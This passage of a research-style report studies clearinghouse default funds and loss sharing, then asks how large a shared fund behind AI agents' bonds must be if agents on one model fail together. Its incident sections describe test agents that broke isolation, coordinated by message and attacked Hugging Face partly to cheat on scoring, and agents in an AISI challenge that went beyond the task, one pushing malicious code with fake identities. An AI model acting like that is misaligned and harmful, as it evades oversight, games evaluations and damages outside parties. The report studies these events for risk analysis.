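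Concentration could change, however. When Murphy and Nahai-Williamson wrote, new laws were pushing more firms into clearing, and they expected many to become clients of a few large banks. Such clients often want protection against the same risk, which would increase those banks' stress losses and therefore the Cover 2 requirement. If the new firms instead became members of similar size, Cover 2 would become weaker. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson used losses from a single day and left open whether the pattern was stable over time.

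A second argument is that a clearinghouse only needs to survive until it can refill the fund. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson counted failures over three months, but leading clearinghouses often collect new contributions within a week. If three members failed at random times during a quarter, the chance of all three failing within the same seven days would be less than 2%. On that view, a Cover 2 fund is much safer than the three-month figures suggest.

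But Murphy and Nahai-Williamson acknowledge that defaults cluster strongly, and that no market price exists from which to estimate the chance of several in one week. They used the three-month figure because they had nothing better. Refilling the fund also depends on the surviving members having money to spare, which is least likely when a common shock has weakened them all.

Stress losses also tend to be smaller than the funds. Capponi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, which found that defaults in stressed scenarios would use, on average, less than 20% of the default funds in its sample. A few funds could still be too small, though, and daily tests found such shortfalls in Japan in 2025 and 2026.

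Supervisors' tests of other groups of members also partly support the rule. The Bank of England's 2025 results fit it, but its 2024 results fit only if it is implausible that about 20 non-bank members would fail together. If failures were unrelated, that would be almost impossible. In the copula, its likelihood depends on how bad the shared factor can get. Dozens of members did default together in Hong Kong.

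## How does sharing losses change what members and clearinghouses do?

The way a clearinghouse shares losses affects how much risk its members choose to take. Most of the models in the previous section leave out this effect because they treat each member's chance of failing as fixed.

### Two members and one fund

Suppose a clearinghouse has two members, and each can hold a careful portfolio or a risky one. The careful portfolio never leaves a loss. The risky one earns $3 million more a year but carries a 5% annual chance that the member fails and leaves a loss of $100 million. Those losses average $5 million a year, which is more than the extra $3 million earned, so the members as a group do better without the risky portfolio. Assume that a failed member loses only the money it has posted, and ignore the cost of tying up collateral.

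If each member posts $100 million of initial margin, a risk-taker bears its whole loss, and both members choose to be careful. If each instead pays $50 million into a shared fund, the clearinghouse can still cover one failure with half as much money in total. But a risk-taker then loses only its own $50 million if it fails, or $2.5 million a year on average, because the other member bears the rest. The risky portfolio therefore leaves it $0.5 million ahead. The table shows a member's average result per year if the two members' failures are unrelated.

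| | The other member is careful | The other member takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| This member is careful | $0 | −$2.5 million |
| This member takes the risk | +$0.5 million | −$1.9 million |

Each member does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does, so both take it and each ends up $1.9 million a year worse off than if both had been careful. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost.

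Combining margin with a default fund can remove the temptation to be careless. A member has a reason to be careful once 5% of the money it has at stake exceeds $3 million, so it needs more than $60 million at stake. If each member posts $22 million of margin and pays $39 million into the fund, each has $61 million at stake and the clearinghouse can still cover one failure. The total is $122 million, compared with $200 million for margin alone and $100 million for the fund alone. The model by Capponi and colleagues relies on the same effect.

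Members have more reason to take risks as the membership grows. If thirty members shared a $100 million fund, each would contribute about $3.3 million, and a risk-taker would lose only $0.17 million a year on average to earn $3 million. To put $61 million of each member's own money at stake again, the clearinghouse would have to collect about $59.7 million of it as margin.

### Reasons to watch and to bid

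Sharing losses also gives members a reason to care about one another's risks. In the two-member example, a careful member loses $2.5 million a year on average if the other takes the risk, so it would gain by spending anything less than that to prevent the risk-taking. With 30 members, each careful one loses only $0.17 million a year on average to a single risk-taker, and each can hope that the others will monitor it.

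Members don't normally see one another's positions, so they mostly have to press the clearinghouse for better rules. A member can object to a margin discount or a weak admission test, but it can't easily tell that another member has built up a position like Einar Aas's at Nasdaq.

The survivors also have a reason to bid in the auction of a failed member's contracts, because a smaller loss uses less of their money. A member that provides a tenth of the survivors' contributions saves $100,000 for every $1 million that better bids take off the loss. That is a weak incentive for a member that doesn't want the contracts, which helps explain why some clearinghouses penalize members that don't bid by fining them or using their contributions first.

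The incentive can also disappear in a very large default. When Broker B failed, the survivors' money ran out and the last $30 million came from buyers' gains. If the bidders had accepted $1.50 a barrel instead of $2, the loss would have been $25 million smaller, but only the buyers would have benefited, and a surviving member with no gains to protect would have paid the same amount.

### How much the clearinghouse should have at stake

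The clearinghouse sets the margins and runs the auction, but the members bear most of the loss if it does either badly. In 2014, JPMorgan argued that clearinghouses should put in more of their own capital, and the asset managers BlackRock and PIMCO published similar views, according to Finadium. The median clearinghouse in Heilbron and Schwartz's data supplied only 1.7% of its prefunded resources from its own capital.

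Clearinghouses say their own capital is meant to give them a reason to manage risk well, while margin and the default fund are meant to absorb members' losses. The Bank of England also describes the capital's purpose as an incentive. Its July 2025 consultation proposed a second layer of this capital because the first, which is used before the surviving members' contributions, may run out early in a large default.

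The second layer would be the same size as the first, 25% of the capital a clearinghouse must hold, and would absorb losses in proportion with the surviving members' contributions. In the four-member example, a clearinghouse with a capital requirement of $200 million would have $50 million in each layer. If Members 1 and 3 fail and leave $444 million in losses beyond their own contributions, the clearinghouse pays the first $50 million. The other $394 million is shared proportionally between the $444 million that Members 2 and 4 have paid in and the clearinghouse's second $50 million. The two members lose $354 million and the clearinghouse loses another $40 million, or about ten cents of each dollar of loss after the first $50 million.

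Putting a second layer at stake may be enough to change some of the clearinghouse's decisions. Suppose it could attract trades worth $1.5 million a year in fees by cutting margins, and the cut would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of this default. With one layer at stake, the cut would cost the clearinghouse $1 million a year on average, so it would still gain. With two layers, the cost would rise to $1.8 million, and it would lose money. In either case, the cut would cost the surviving members more than $7 million a year on average, so the clearinghouse would still have far less reason than its members to avoid the default.

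The clearinghouses' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, objects to the plan in its *Response to the Bank of England on Ensuring the Resilience of CCPs* (2025). It argues that clearinghouses already have a business reason to avoid losses, and that the first layer provides any further incentive they need. It adds that members create the risk and would have less reason to help manage it if clearinghouses paid more. The federation gives no data on whether clearinghouses with more money at stake behave differently, and the Bank's argument for the second layer is also about incentives.

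Aas's default at Nasdaq shows how little a small stake can deter. Nasdaq lost €7 million of its own capital and was later fined 300 million kronor, about four times as much. Neither the stake nor the prospect of a fine had led it to charge Aas for the size of his position. One case can't show whether a larger stake would have. The same doubt would apply to a model developer that put its own money behind the bonds of agents running on its model.

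The two sides also disagree about what other countries do. The federation calls the second layer a "UK-only uplift" that EU rules don't require, though it acknowledges the Bank's reasoning that the amount would match what UK clearinghouses hold under the EU's method. The governor of the Bank of England told the chancellor that the proposal was consistent with other major jurisdictions.

The Bank considered setting a separate percentage for each clearinghouse, but decided this would add complexity and suggest more precision than the Bank had. It also proposed that clearinghouses refill the second layer within a month of using it, a deadline the federation considers very tight in a crisis. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, supports the Bank's general aim of making clearinghouses more resilient.

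The Bank said it would publish final rules no earlier than the end of June 2026, and Grant Thornton's *Clearing the way* gives the second half of the year. The Bank doesn't appear to have published them by early October. After publication, clearinghouses would have two years to build up the second layer, so that layer is unlikely to be fully in place before the second half of 2028.

### Who pays at the US Treasury clearinghouse

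The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) clears US government bonds and the short-term loans secured on them. It has no separate default fund for this business. Each member's margin covers its own failure, and all members' margin together serves as the shared fund, sized to Cover 1. In July 2026 FICC asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let it separate the shared fund from margin, according to the SEC's *Fixed Income Clearing Corporation; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

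FICC would protect surviving members' margin from other members' losses and collect a new fund in cash, sized to Cover 2. A member's share would depend on its stressed loss over initial margin, averaged over 12 months, with an initial minimum of $1 million. FICC currently shares out losses mainly in proportion to members' margin.

The change could shift costs from large dealers to small ones, or the reverse. Suppose a large dealer posts $900 million of margin and could leave a further loss of $300 million in a stress scenario, while a small one posts $100 million and could leave a further loss of $100 million. The small dealer would pay 10% of a shared loss now and 25% under the new method. If its stressed loss were only $20 million, it would pay about 6% under the new method.

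FICC expects the separation to let members conclude that bank capital rules don't require them to hold capital against their margin. Only members subject to those rules, such as banks, would get this saving, but every member except investment funds and firms that take part only as cash lenders would have to find cash for the new fund.

According to FICC, its members "generally expressed support" before the filing. Smaller brokers then complained to the SEC that they would have to pay for the clearinghouse's largest members. On 10 September the SEC said it needed more time to decide, as Corso reported in *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* (2026). The dispute was continuing at the end of October, when Pielichata reported in *Non-bank dealers urge rethink on FICC default fund reshuffle* (2026) that non-bank dealers feared taking on a disproportionate share of the risk.

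The complaint has some basis. The fund would be sized to the two largest groups of members and could grow within a month, while each member's share would follow a 12-month average. In the four-member example, Member 1's clients added $220 million to the Cover 2 requirement. The other three members would pay $54 million of that if shares followed current exposures, but about $151 million if shares hadn't yet changed. FICC would also count investment funds' stressed losses when sizing the fund, but those investment funds wouldn't contribute.

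FICC has planned for part of this problem. It could charge extra margin to a member whose losses would raise the fund by more than 20% in a month, and it could adjust a member's contribution when the member's business expands. The 19.8% increase in the example would fall just short of that threshold.

The proposal would also change how members behave during a crisis. FICC can currently bill members in successive rounds, and a member can cap its bill only by giving notice that it is leaving. FICC worries that this could cause many members to leave at once, just when it needs them to stay and bid. The proposal would cap a member's bill for all failures within five business days at twice its required fund contribution, whether it stayed or left. FICC acknowledges that this could leave it with less money in an extreme case.

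In a similar dispute at the Options Clearing Corporation, retail brokers oppose a plan to change how it divides its fund. Bank of America, Citadel Securities and Goldman Sachs support the plan, arguing that the members causing the fund to grow don't pay for the increase, according to The Business Times' *Goldman, BOA, Citadel clash with retail brokers over options clearing*. Fidelity, one of the retail brokers, has urged the SEC to reject the plan, which it estimates would raise its contribution by more than 70% to nearly $1 billion.

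### Merging default funds in Japan

The Japan Securities Clearing Corporation (JSCC) wants to share losses more widely. Lai (2026) reported in March, in *JSCC considers default fund consolidation*, that the clearinghouse was seeking efficiency gains as it cleared more products and more foreign firms joined.

A merged fund can be smaller than the funds it replaces. Suppose the two costliest members in share-index futures would leave losses of $300 million and $200 million if they failed, and two other members would leave $150 million and $100 million in commodity futures. Separate Cover 2 funds would need $750 million in total, but a merged fund would need only $500 million. If all four members failed together, the separate funds would cover the losses, while the merged fund would be $250 million short. If the same two members were the costliest in both markets, they could leave $750 million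 in losses between them, and merging would save nothing.

Members have resisted JSCC's plan to merge its futures default funds, and by September they were asking it to keep commodities fully separate because the risks are different (Lai, 2026, *JSCC faces pushback on plans to merge futures default funds*). If the funds were merged, a firm that trades only share-index futures would have to pay for a failure in oil or metals, where it may be unable to judge the risks or bid for the contracts. Nasdaq's separate commodity fund limited the damage when Aas defaulted.

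### When pooling works

Both sets of objections come from members that expect to survive and pay. Members that expect to fail together have different incentives. If the risky portfolios in the earlier example of a two-member clearinghouse contain the same bet, and both members take the risk, both fail in the same 5% of years. Neither ever pays for the other's failure, because it has already lost its own money. Each then gains $0.5 million a year on average, instead of losing $1.9 million.

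Staying careful while the other member takes the risk still costs $2.5 million a year, so each member has a stronger reason to join the bet and no reason to stop the other. When both fail, they lose $200 million but the fund covers only $100 million, so the people the clearinghouse owes bear the remaining $100 million.

Pooling therefore works when members differ enough that most survive a crisis and can pay for the losses of those that fail. Members, or the clearinghouse acting for them, must also be able to see each other's risk and charge for it, because otherwise careful members subsidise reckless ones.

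## Do agents that run on one model fail together?

A shared fund behind agents' bonds would depend on most agents causing no losses while a few do. Many copies of one model could cause losses in the same week for at least three reasons.

Agents that run on one model could fail together in three ways. The first is a shared fault. The developer might release a bad update, the service that runs the model might go down while agents are halfway through making payments, or the same misleading document might reach every copy. The second is that copies with no contact with each other might face similar situations and respond in the same harmful way, for instance by breaking a rule to finish a task they can't finish otherwise. The third is coordination, where agents exchange messages and act together.

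| Cause of joint failure | Evidence that would show how strongly it links agents |
|---|---|
| Shared fault | Records of past updates and outages and how many agents each affected; tests that give many copies the same misleading input |
| Same choice made separately | Repeated runs of isolated copies in the same situation and in variations of it |
| Coordination | Message logs, and a comparison between agents that can communicate and agents that can't |

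A guarantor would need to know why the agents fail together, because the remedies differ. Staggering updates limits the reach of a shared fault and closing message channels limits coordination, but neither would stop copies of a model from independently making the same bad choice.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Most of the measurements so far come from test questions, so they mainly concern failures caused by misleading inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to a second set of about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random guesses among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. In the first set, agreement was about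 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

Links between models can be hard to see. In the second set, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A guarantor that grouped agents by model name would have put agents running on these models in separate groups, much as a clearinghouse might overlook that two members have the same owner.

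The percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, but not how often both err. If two models each miss 20% of questions independently, both miss 4%. If they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer to only 2.4% of all questions.

Raw agreement can also be high because a question has one tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer ten sets of test questions five times each. They then compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with the rate expected from how often each model erred and how often other models' wrong answers matched on the same question. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum, pairs averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, with the lowest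 average for the models whose writing had the least in common.

The correction is right for judging whether two models are alike, but it would understate a guarantor's risk, because an input that misleads nearly every model still causes many losses at once.

Uncorrected figures from 2026 are much higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some of that correlation probably comes from surprising outcomes,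 which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Two copies given the same task

All of these studies compare different models, whereas a model group consists of copies of one. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested copies of the same model. It gave two agents the same retail or finance task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scored each agent with fixed code rather than a model judge. The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from a different company. Each pairing covered 6,000 tasks.

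| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both would fail if unrelated | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% |

Sharing a model raised the overlap, and the difference was statistically clear. But agents running models from different companies still failed together on 79% of the tasks that either failed, so most of the overlap seems to come from tasks that are hard for all of these models. When two agents ran different models, it made no consistent difference whether one company made both. The overlap for different models from the same company was lower, at 74%, mainly because the smaller model failed more often on its own.

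In this experiment the first agent handed its work to the second, so some joint failures may have been one error passed along. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tried arrangements in which agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Two copies of one model still failed together on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Because neither copy could pass an error to the other, this is the best evidence here that separate copies make the same mistakes.

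In the main experiment, the correlation between the two copies' failures was 0.92. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson gave their hypothetical clearing members a copula correlation of 30%, which is about 0.1 when measured the same way.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, though. Both agents always received the same task, but in practice one agent might book travel while another pays invoices, and their errors would coincide only if something affected both. The tasks were also short and the agents failed nearly 40% of them, whereas a bond would cover rare and expensive failures. All the same-model pairs ran on one fairly small model, with a setting that kept its answers nearly the same each time.

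Without such data, some designers assume that agents sharing a model will tend to fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that a panel of AI agents approve risky changes to computer systems before anyone makes them. When the panel's members share a model and no better evidence is available, the system assumes, as a precaution, that the correlation between their errors is high, up to 1.0.

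### What a correlation leaves out

A guarantor couldn't work out how often hundreds of copies fail together from the correlation between two copies, even if that correlation were known precisely. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined this problem because engineers often calculate a group's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its agents. By that method, four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks would all succeed on 32% of them. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the only safe estimate of how often all four succeed is zero, because each agent might fail on a different quarter of the tasks.

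Their alternative is to measure how often small groups of agents succeed together and calculate the lowest success rate for the whole group that is consistent with those measurements. In a test of four copies of one model on 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53% of the time. Using only data on single agents and pairs, the method could guarantee a rate of at least about 25%. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41%.

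They also tested the Gaussian copula, the kind of model that Murphy and Nahai-Williamson applied to clearing members. They simulated three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, and linked their failures using either the copula or an alternative that gives the same results for any two agents. All three agents succeeded 39% of the time under the copula and 33% under the alternative. Since the figures for single agents and pairs are the same, the chance that all three fail must be six points higher under the alternative.

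Collecting more data made the problem worse. When the simulated agents followed the alternative, the copula's estimate of the lowest plausible success rate should have held in 95% of trials. It held in 36% with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because the estimate became more precise around the wrong number. Someone sizing a fund from pairs of agents could make the same mistake and would notice it only when many agents failed.

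### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. It was written by METR, which evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research.

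About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They were mostly looking for information about how the test was scored, so they could cheat.

The other 500 agents, which did not join the attack, are weak evidence that copies of a model would make different choices, because most of them may have stopped running before it began or arrived too late to take part. METR found that 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of those joined it, some perhaps only briefly. At most about 50 of the 500 came from that group.

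It is unclear from this case whether the agents acted together because they shared a disposition or because they talked to each other. Messages clearly mattered, since participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent announced a way into Hugging Face's systems. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

The agents also seem to have been already inclined to act alike. Some had set up a separate message board about five hours before the main one, and two agents seem to have invented the same system of personal mailboxes independently. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, and suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, sharing a model may make coordination easier.

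A shared fault in the test also contributed. Many of its tasks were mistakenly impossible to solve as intended, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. All three causes of joint failure were therefore present, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model and about 5% on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. A bond scheme that tracked each model group separately would have recorded two joint failures, even though the agents were cooperating.

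To learn what the agents would have done alone, someone would have to put isolated copies in the same situation. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation needs access that includes being able to run all the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. It would also help to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records and found that they made errors.

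### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected it.

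| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5.

Copies of Mythos 5 didn't all behave alike, since about four runs in five stayed within the limits of the test, but the runs also differed in setup. AISI used two versions of the simulated network, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. If most of the nine runs that broke the rules had that mistake, the rate among copies that received it may be far higher than 21%. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents broke the rules with correct instructions.

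The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind, so some of the nine runs may have happened because of earlier ones.

A low failure rate per run would be weak evidence about joint failure even if the runs had been independent. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs fail. Each run might carry a 1% risk whatever the situation, or one situation in 100 might make every copy fail. Tests of single copies in varied situations would show a 1% rate in both cases. If 1,000 copies meet the same situation each week, the first case produces about ten failures a week, while the second produces none in most weeks and 1,000 in an occasional week.

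### The range the evidence allows

The link between copies' failures therefore depends on two numbers. The first is the share of copies that fail when they all face the same problem, such as a misleading document or an impossible task. The second is the share of all failures that have such a common cause. If failures are rare and those without a common cause are unrelated, the correlation between two copies' failures is roughly the product of these two numbers.

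Some evidence is available on the first number. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, when one copy failed a task, another copy failed it too about 90% of the time. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for several hours joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they had been talking to each other. The Mythos 5 runs suggest a figure nearer 20%, but those runs didn't all have the same instructions. None of these studies measured the second number, so the table uses three assumed values for it.

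| Share of copies that fail when a common cause occurs | Common causes produce 10% of failures | 50% of failures | 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The evidence is therefore consistent with a correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9. The lower half of the table includes values close to those Murphy and Nahai-Williamson assumed for banks, and values at which most of a model group would fail together.

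Running more test questions wouldn't narrow this range much, because every copy in a test gets the same input by design. Measuring how often copies get the same input in ordinary use would require records of many agents over many periods, including periods when nothing went wrong. Each model would need its own records, since Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in the same challenge, and a new version of a model could behave differently again.

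## How large would a fund for agents on one model have to be?

Estimates of the correlation between two copies' failures range from almost zero to about 0.9, but a guarantor would still have to decide how much money to collect. It could avoid choosing a correlation by following Cover 2, under which a clearinghouse specifies the failures its fund must survive without estimating how likely they are.

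Published proposals for agent collateral set it one job or one agent at a time. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment standard and gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An underwriter charges the customer a $0.20 premium and requires the agent's provider to lock up $1. If the agent loses the money, the provider can forfeit its $1, and the underwriter reimburses the customer up to an agreed limit. The paper cites clearinghouse margin as a precedent but lets underwriters choose their own risk models. If 1,000 such jobs ran on one model and all failed in the same hour, and the policies covered the full $10, the underwriter would owe $9,000 beyond the forfeited collateral, having collected $200 in premiums.

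*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes capping the total penalties an agent could owe, with a higher cap for agents that do better in adversarial tests. It mentions bonds of computing time as one way to enforce the caps. The caps apply to each agent separately, so 1,000 copies of one model would get the same limits as 1,000 unrelated agents. Each agent would also register a digital fingerprint of its model's architecture and weights. Matching fingerprints would show which agents share a model, which is part of what a guarantor needs to know. But a slightly modified copy would have a different fingerprint and could look unrelated.

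### From members to agents

The scheme below is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't appear in either proposal. It has the same structure as a clearinghouse's resources but different components.

| At a clearinghouse | In the agent scheme |
|---|---|
| Clearing member | Agent instance |
| Initial margin | Bond |
| Default fund | Fund that the owners of all the agents pay into |
| Member and its affiliates | Model group |
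| Skin in the game | Stake from the model's developer or the scheme's operator |
| Stress scenario | Named event, such as a faulty update, that makes agents cause losses |

The fourth row affects the result most. Agents on one model may have hundreds of unrelated owners, so a guarantor that grouped them only by ownership, as clearinghouses group affiliates, would treat them as separate.

### 1,000 agents with equal bonds

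Suppose a scheme covers 1,000 agents. Each has a $10,000 bond and could cause a $15,000 loss in a stress scenario. The uncovered $5,000 corresponds to a clearinghouse member's stressed loss over initial margin. If every agent failed, the uncovered losses would total $5 million.

Applying Cover 2 to individual instances would require a fund of 10, enough for two agents. This is an extreme case of the weakness that Murphy and Nahai-Williamson found when members are equal. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing before the owners can refill the fund, ten fail on average, causing losses of 50. A fund of 10 would run out in more than 99% of such periods even if the failures were unrelated.

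A guarantor could instead choose a fund large enough for 99.9% of periods. If failures are unrelated, no more than 21 agents fail in that share of periods, so the fund needs 105, or about 0.1 per agent. Pooling then looks very attractive, because each owner has about 10.1 at stake instead of the 15 needed for full collateral.

### The large-pool formula

When failures are linked, the calculation can start from the score model that Murphy and Nahai-Williamson used for clearing members, with Z as the shared factor and ρ as the correlation. Once Z is known, the remaining differences between agents are independent. In a large pool they average out, so the share of agents that fail almost equals each agent's chance of failing given Z. That chance is

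Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Z) ÷ √(1 − ρ)],

where p is the overall chance of failure, Φ(x) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. A low value of Z is bad for every agent. To find the share that fails at percentile q, replace Z with its equally bad value, −Φ⁻¹(q):

share failing = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(q)) ÷ √(1 − ρ)].

Vasicek introduced this approach for loan portfolios in 1991, and the "Basel II" formula in international bank capital rules is based on it, according to *Structured climate financing* (2020).

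Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.090. With ρ at 0.3, the expression in brackets is (−2.326 + 0.548 × 3.090) ÷ 0.837, or about −0.76. Φ of that is 22.4%, so 224 agents fail and the fund must hold about 1,120. With ρ at 0.9, the expression is (−2.326 + 0.949 × 3.090) ÷ 0.316, or about 1.91. Φ of that is 97.2%, so 972 agents fail and the fund must hold about 4,860.

| Basis for the fund | Agents it covers | Fund | Contribution per agent |
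|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 2 by instance | 2 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 99.9th percentile, unrelated failures | 21 | 105 | 0.1 |
| 99.9th percentile, ρ = 0.3 | 224 | 1,120 | 1.1 |
| 99.9th percentile, ρ = 0.9 | 972 | 4,860 | 4.9 |
| Cover-all | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

The formula can't be used for the second row because it averages out chance differences between individual agents and would give only 50. These differences matter much less when the agents share a factor. *The Underlying Dynamics of Credit Correlations* (2010) cites earlier work that found the approximation quite accurate for large losses even with about 100 borrowers.

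As with clearing members, ρ is the correlation between the agents' scores, and it overstates how often they fail together. At a ρ of 0.3, if one agent fails, the chance that a particular other one also fails rises from 1% to about 5.5%. At 0.9, it rises to about 54%. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two copies, not between their scores. When each agent has a 1% chance of failing, matching that figure would take a ρ above 0.99, and the fund would be 5,000.

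A guarantor that isn't sure of the correlation can't safely average the fund sizes for its possible values. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) treats the correlation as random and averages the loss distribution over its possible values. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 in the 1,000-agent example, this method gives a fund of about 4,500, while the midpoint of the funds calculated separately for each correlation is about 3,000. Nearly all of the extreme losses come from the higher correlation, so that value largely determines the fund.

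Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar result by simulation in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper with illustrative numbers. They estimate the capital needed per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99th percentile. An agent on its own needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are unrelated and $782 if they all share one model.

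The saving from pooling therefore shrinks in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation but doesn't disappear. They explain the $782 by saying that a shared model makes failures almost perfectly linked, which earns no credit for diversification. The link seems weaker than that in their results, because each agent would need the full $2,245 if the failures coincided exactly.

### Covering whole model groups

Suppose the 1,000 agents run on three models, with 600 on the first, 300 on the second and 100 on the third. The guarantor now treats each model group as one participant and assumes that every agent in a failing group causes its own stressed loss.

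| Model group | Agents | Loss beyond bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 3,000 |
| Model B | 300 | 1,500 |
| Model C | 100 | 500 |
| Cover 1 by group | | 3,000 |
| Cover 2 by group | | 4,500 |

Cover 2 by group needs 450 times as much money as Cover 2 by instance, although no agent's tasks or limits have changed. It also needs 90% as much as cover-all, so each owner would pay 4.5 into the fund to avoid adding 5 to the bond.

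Cover 1 leaves more room for pooling. The guarantor charges 3 per agent to collect 3,000, so each owner has 13 at stake instead of 15. Suppose a faulty update makes every agent on Model A cause a loss of 15.

| Layer | Amount used | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | | 9,000 |
| Bonds of the 600 failed agents | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Fund contributions of the 600 failed agents | 1,800 | 1,200 |
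| Fund contributions of the 400 surviving agents | 1,200 | none |

The fund pays every victim and is then empty, so the owners of the surviving agents lose everything they paid into it, even though their agents did nothing wrong.

A stake from Model A's developer would reduce the survivors' loss. If the developer had posted 500, to be used before the survivors' money, they would lose 700, or 1.75 each. The developer would have to post this money in advance, because a company whose main product has just failed may have trouble raising it.

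The cost of refilling the fund depends on what the owners of the 600 failed agents do next.

| What those owners do | Largest group afterwards | New Cover 1 fund | New charge per agent | Each survivor's total, including the 3 already lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the scheme | 300 | 1,500 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Return once Model A is fixed | 600 | 3,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Move to Model B | 900 | 4,500 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

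Survivors still own the new contribution, but they have to find the cash at once. Moving to another model is a natural response to a failure, but it costs the survivors the most because it makes the largest group even larger. If a second group fails before the fund is refilled, its victims can draw only on the bonds.

The scheme could still be worth joining. Each owner avoids posting 2 in collateral, which saves 0.2 a year if collateral costs 10% a year. If all of Model A's agents fail together in 1% of years, those failures cost an owner on Model B or C an average of 0.03 a year. Ignoring failures of the smaller groups, the saving exceeds the average loss unless Model A's agents fail together more than about once in 15 years.

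However, the costs fall unevenly. When Model B fails, its agents' own contributions cover 900 of the 1,500 loss, and the other 700 agents, including those on Model A, pay 0.86 each. When Model A fails, each agent on Model B pays 3. Clearinghouses can charge an outsized member more margin. But if the guarantor charged the whole Cover 1 fund to the owners on Model A, each would pay 5. Together with their bonds, they would then be posting full collateral and would have no reason to join a pool.

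### One model leaves nothing to pool

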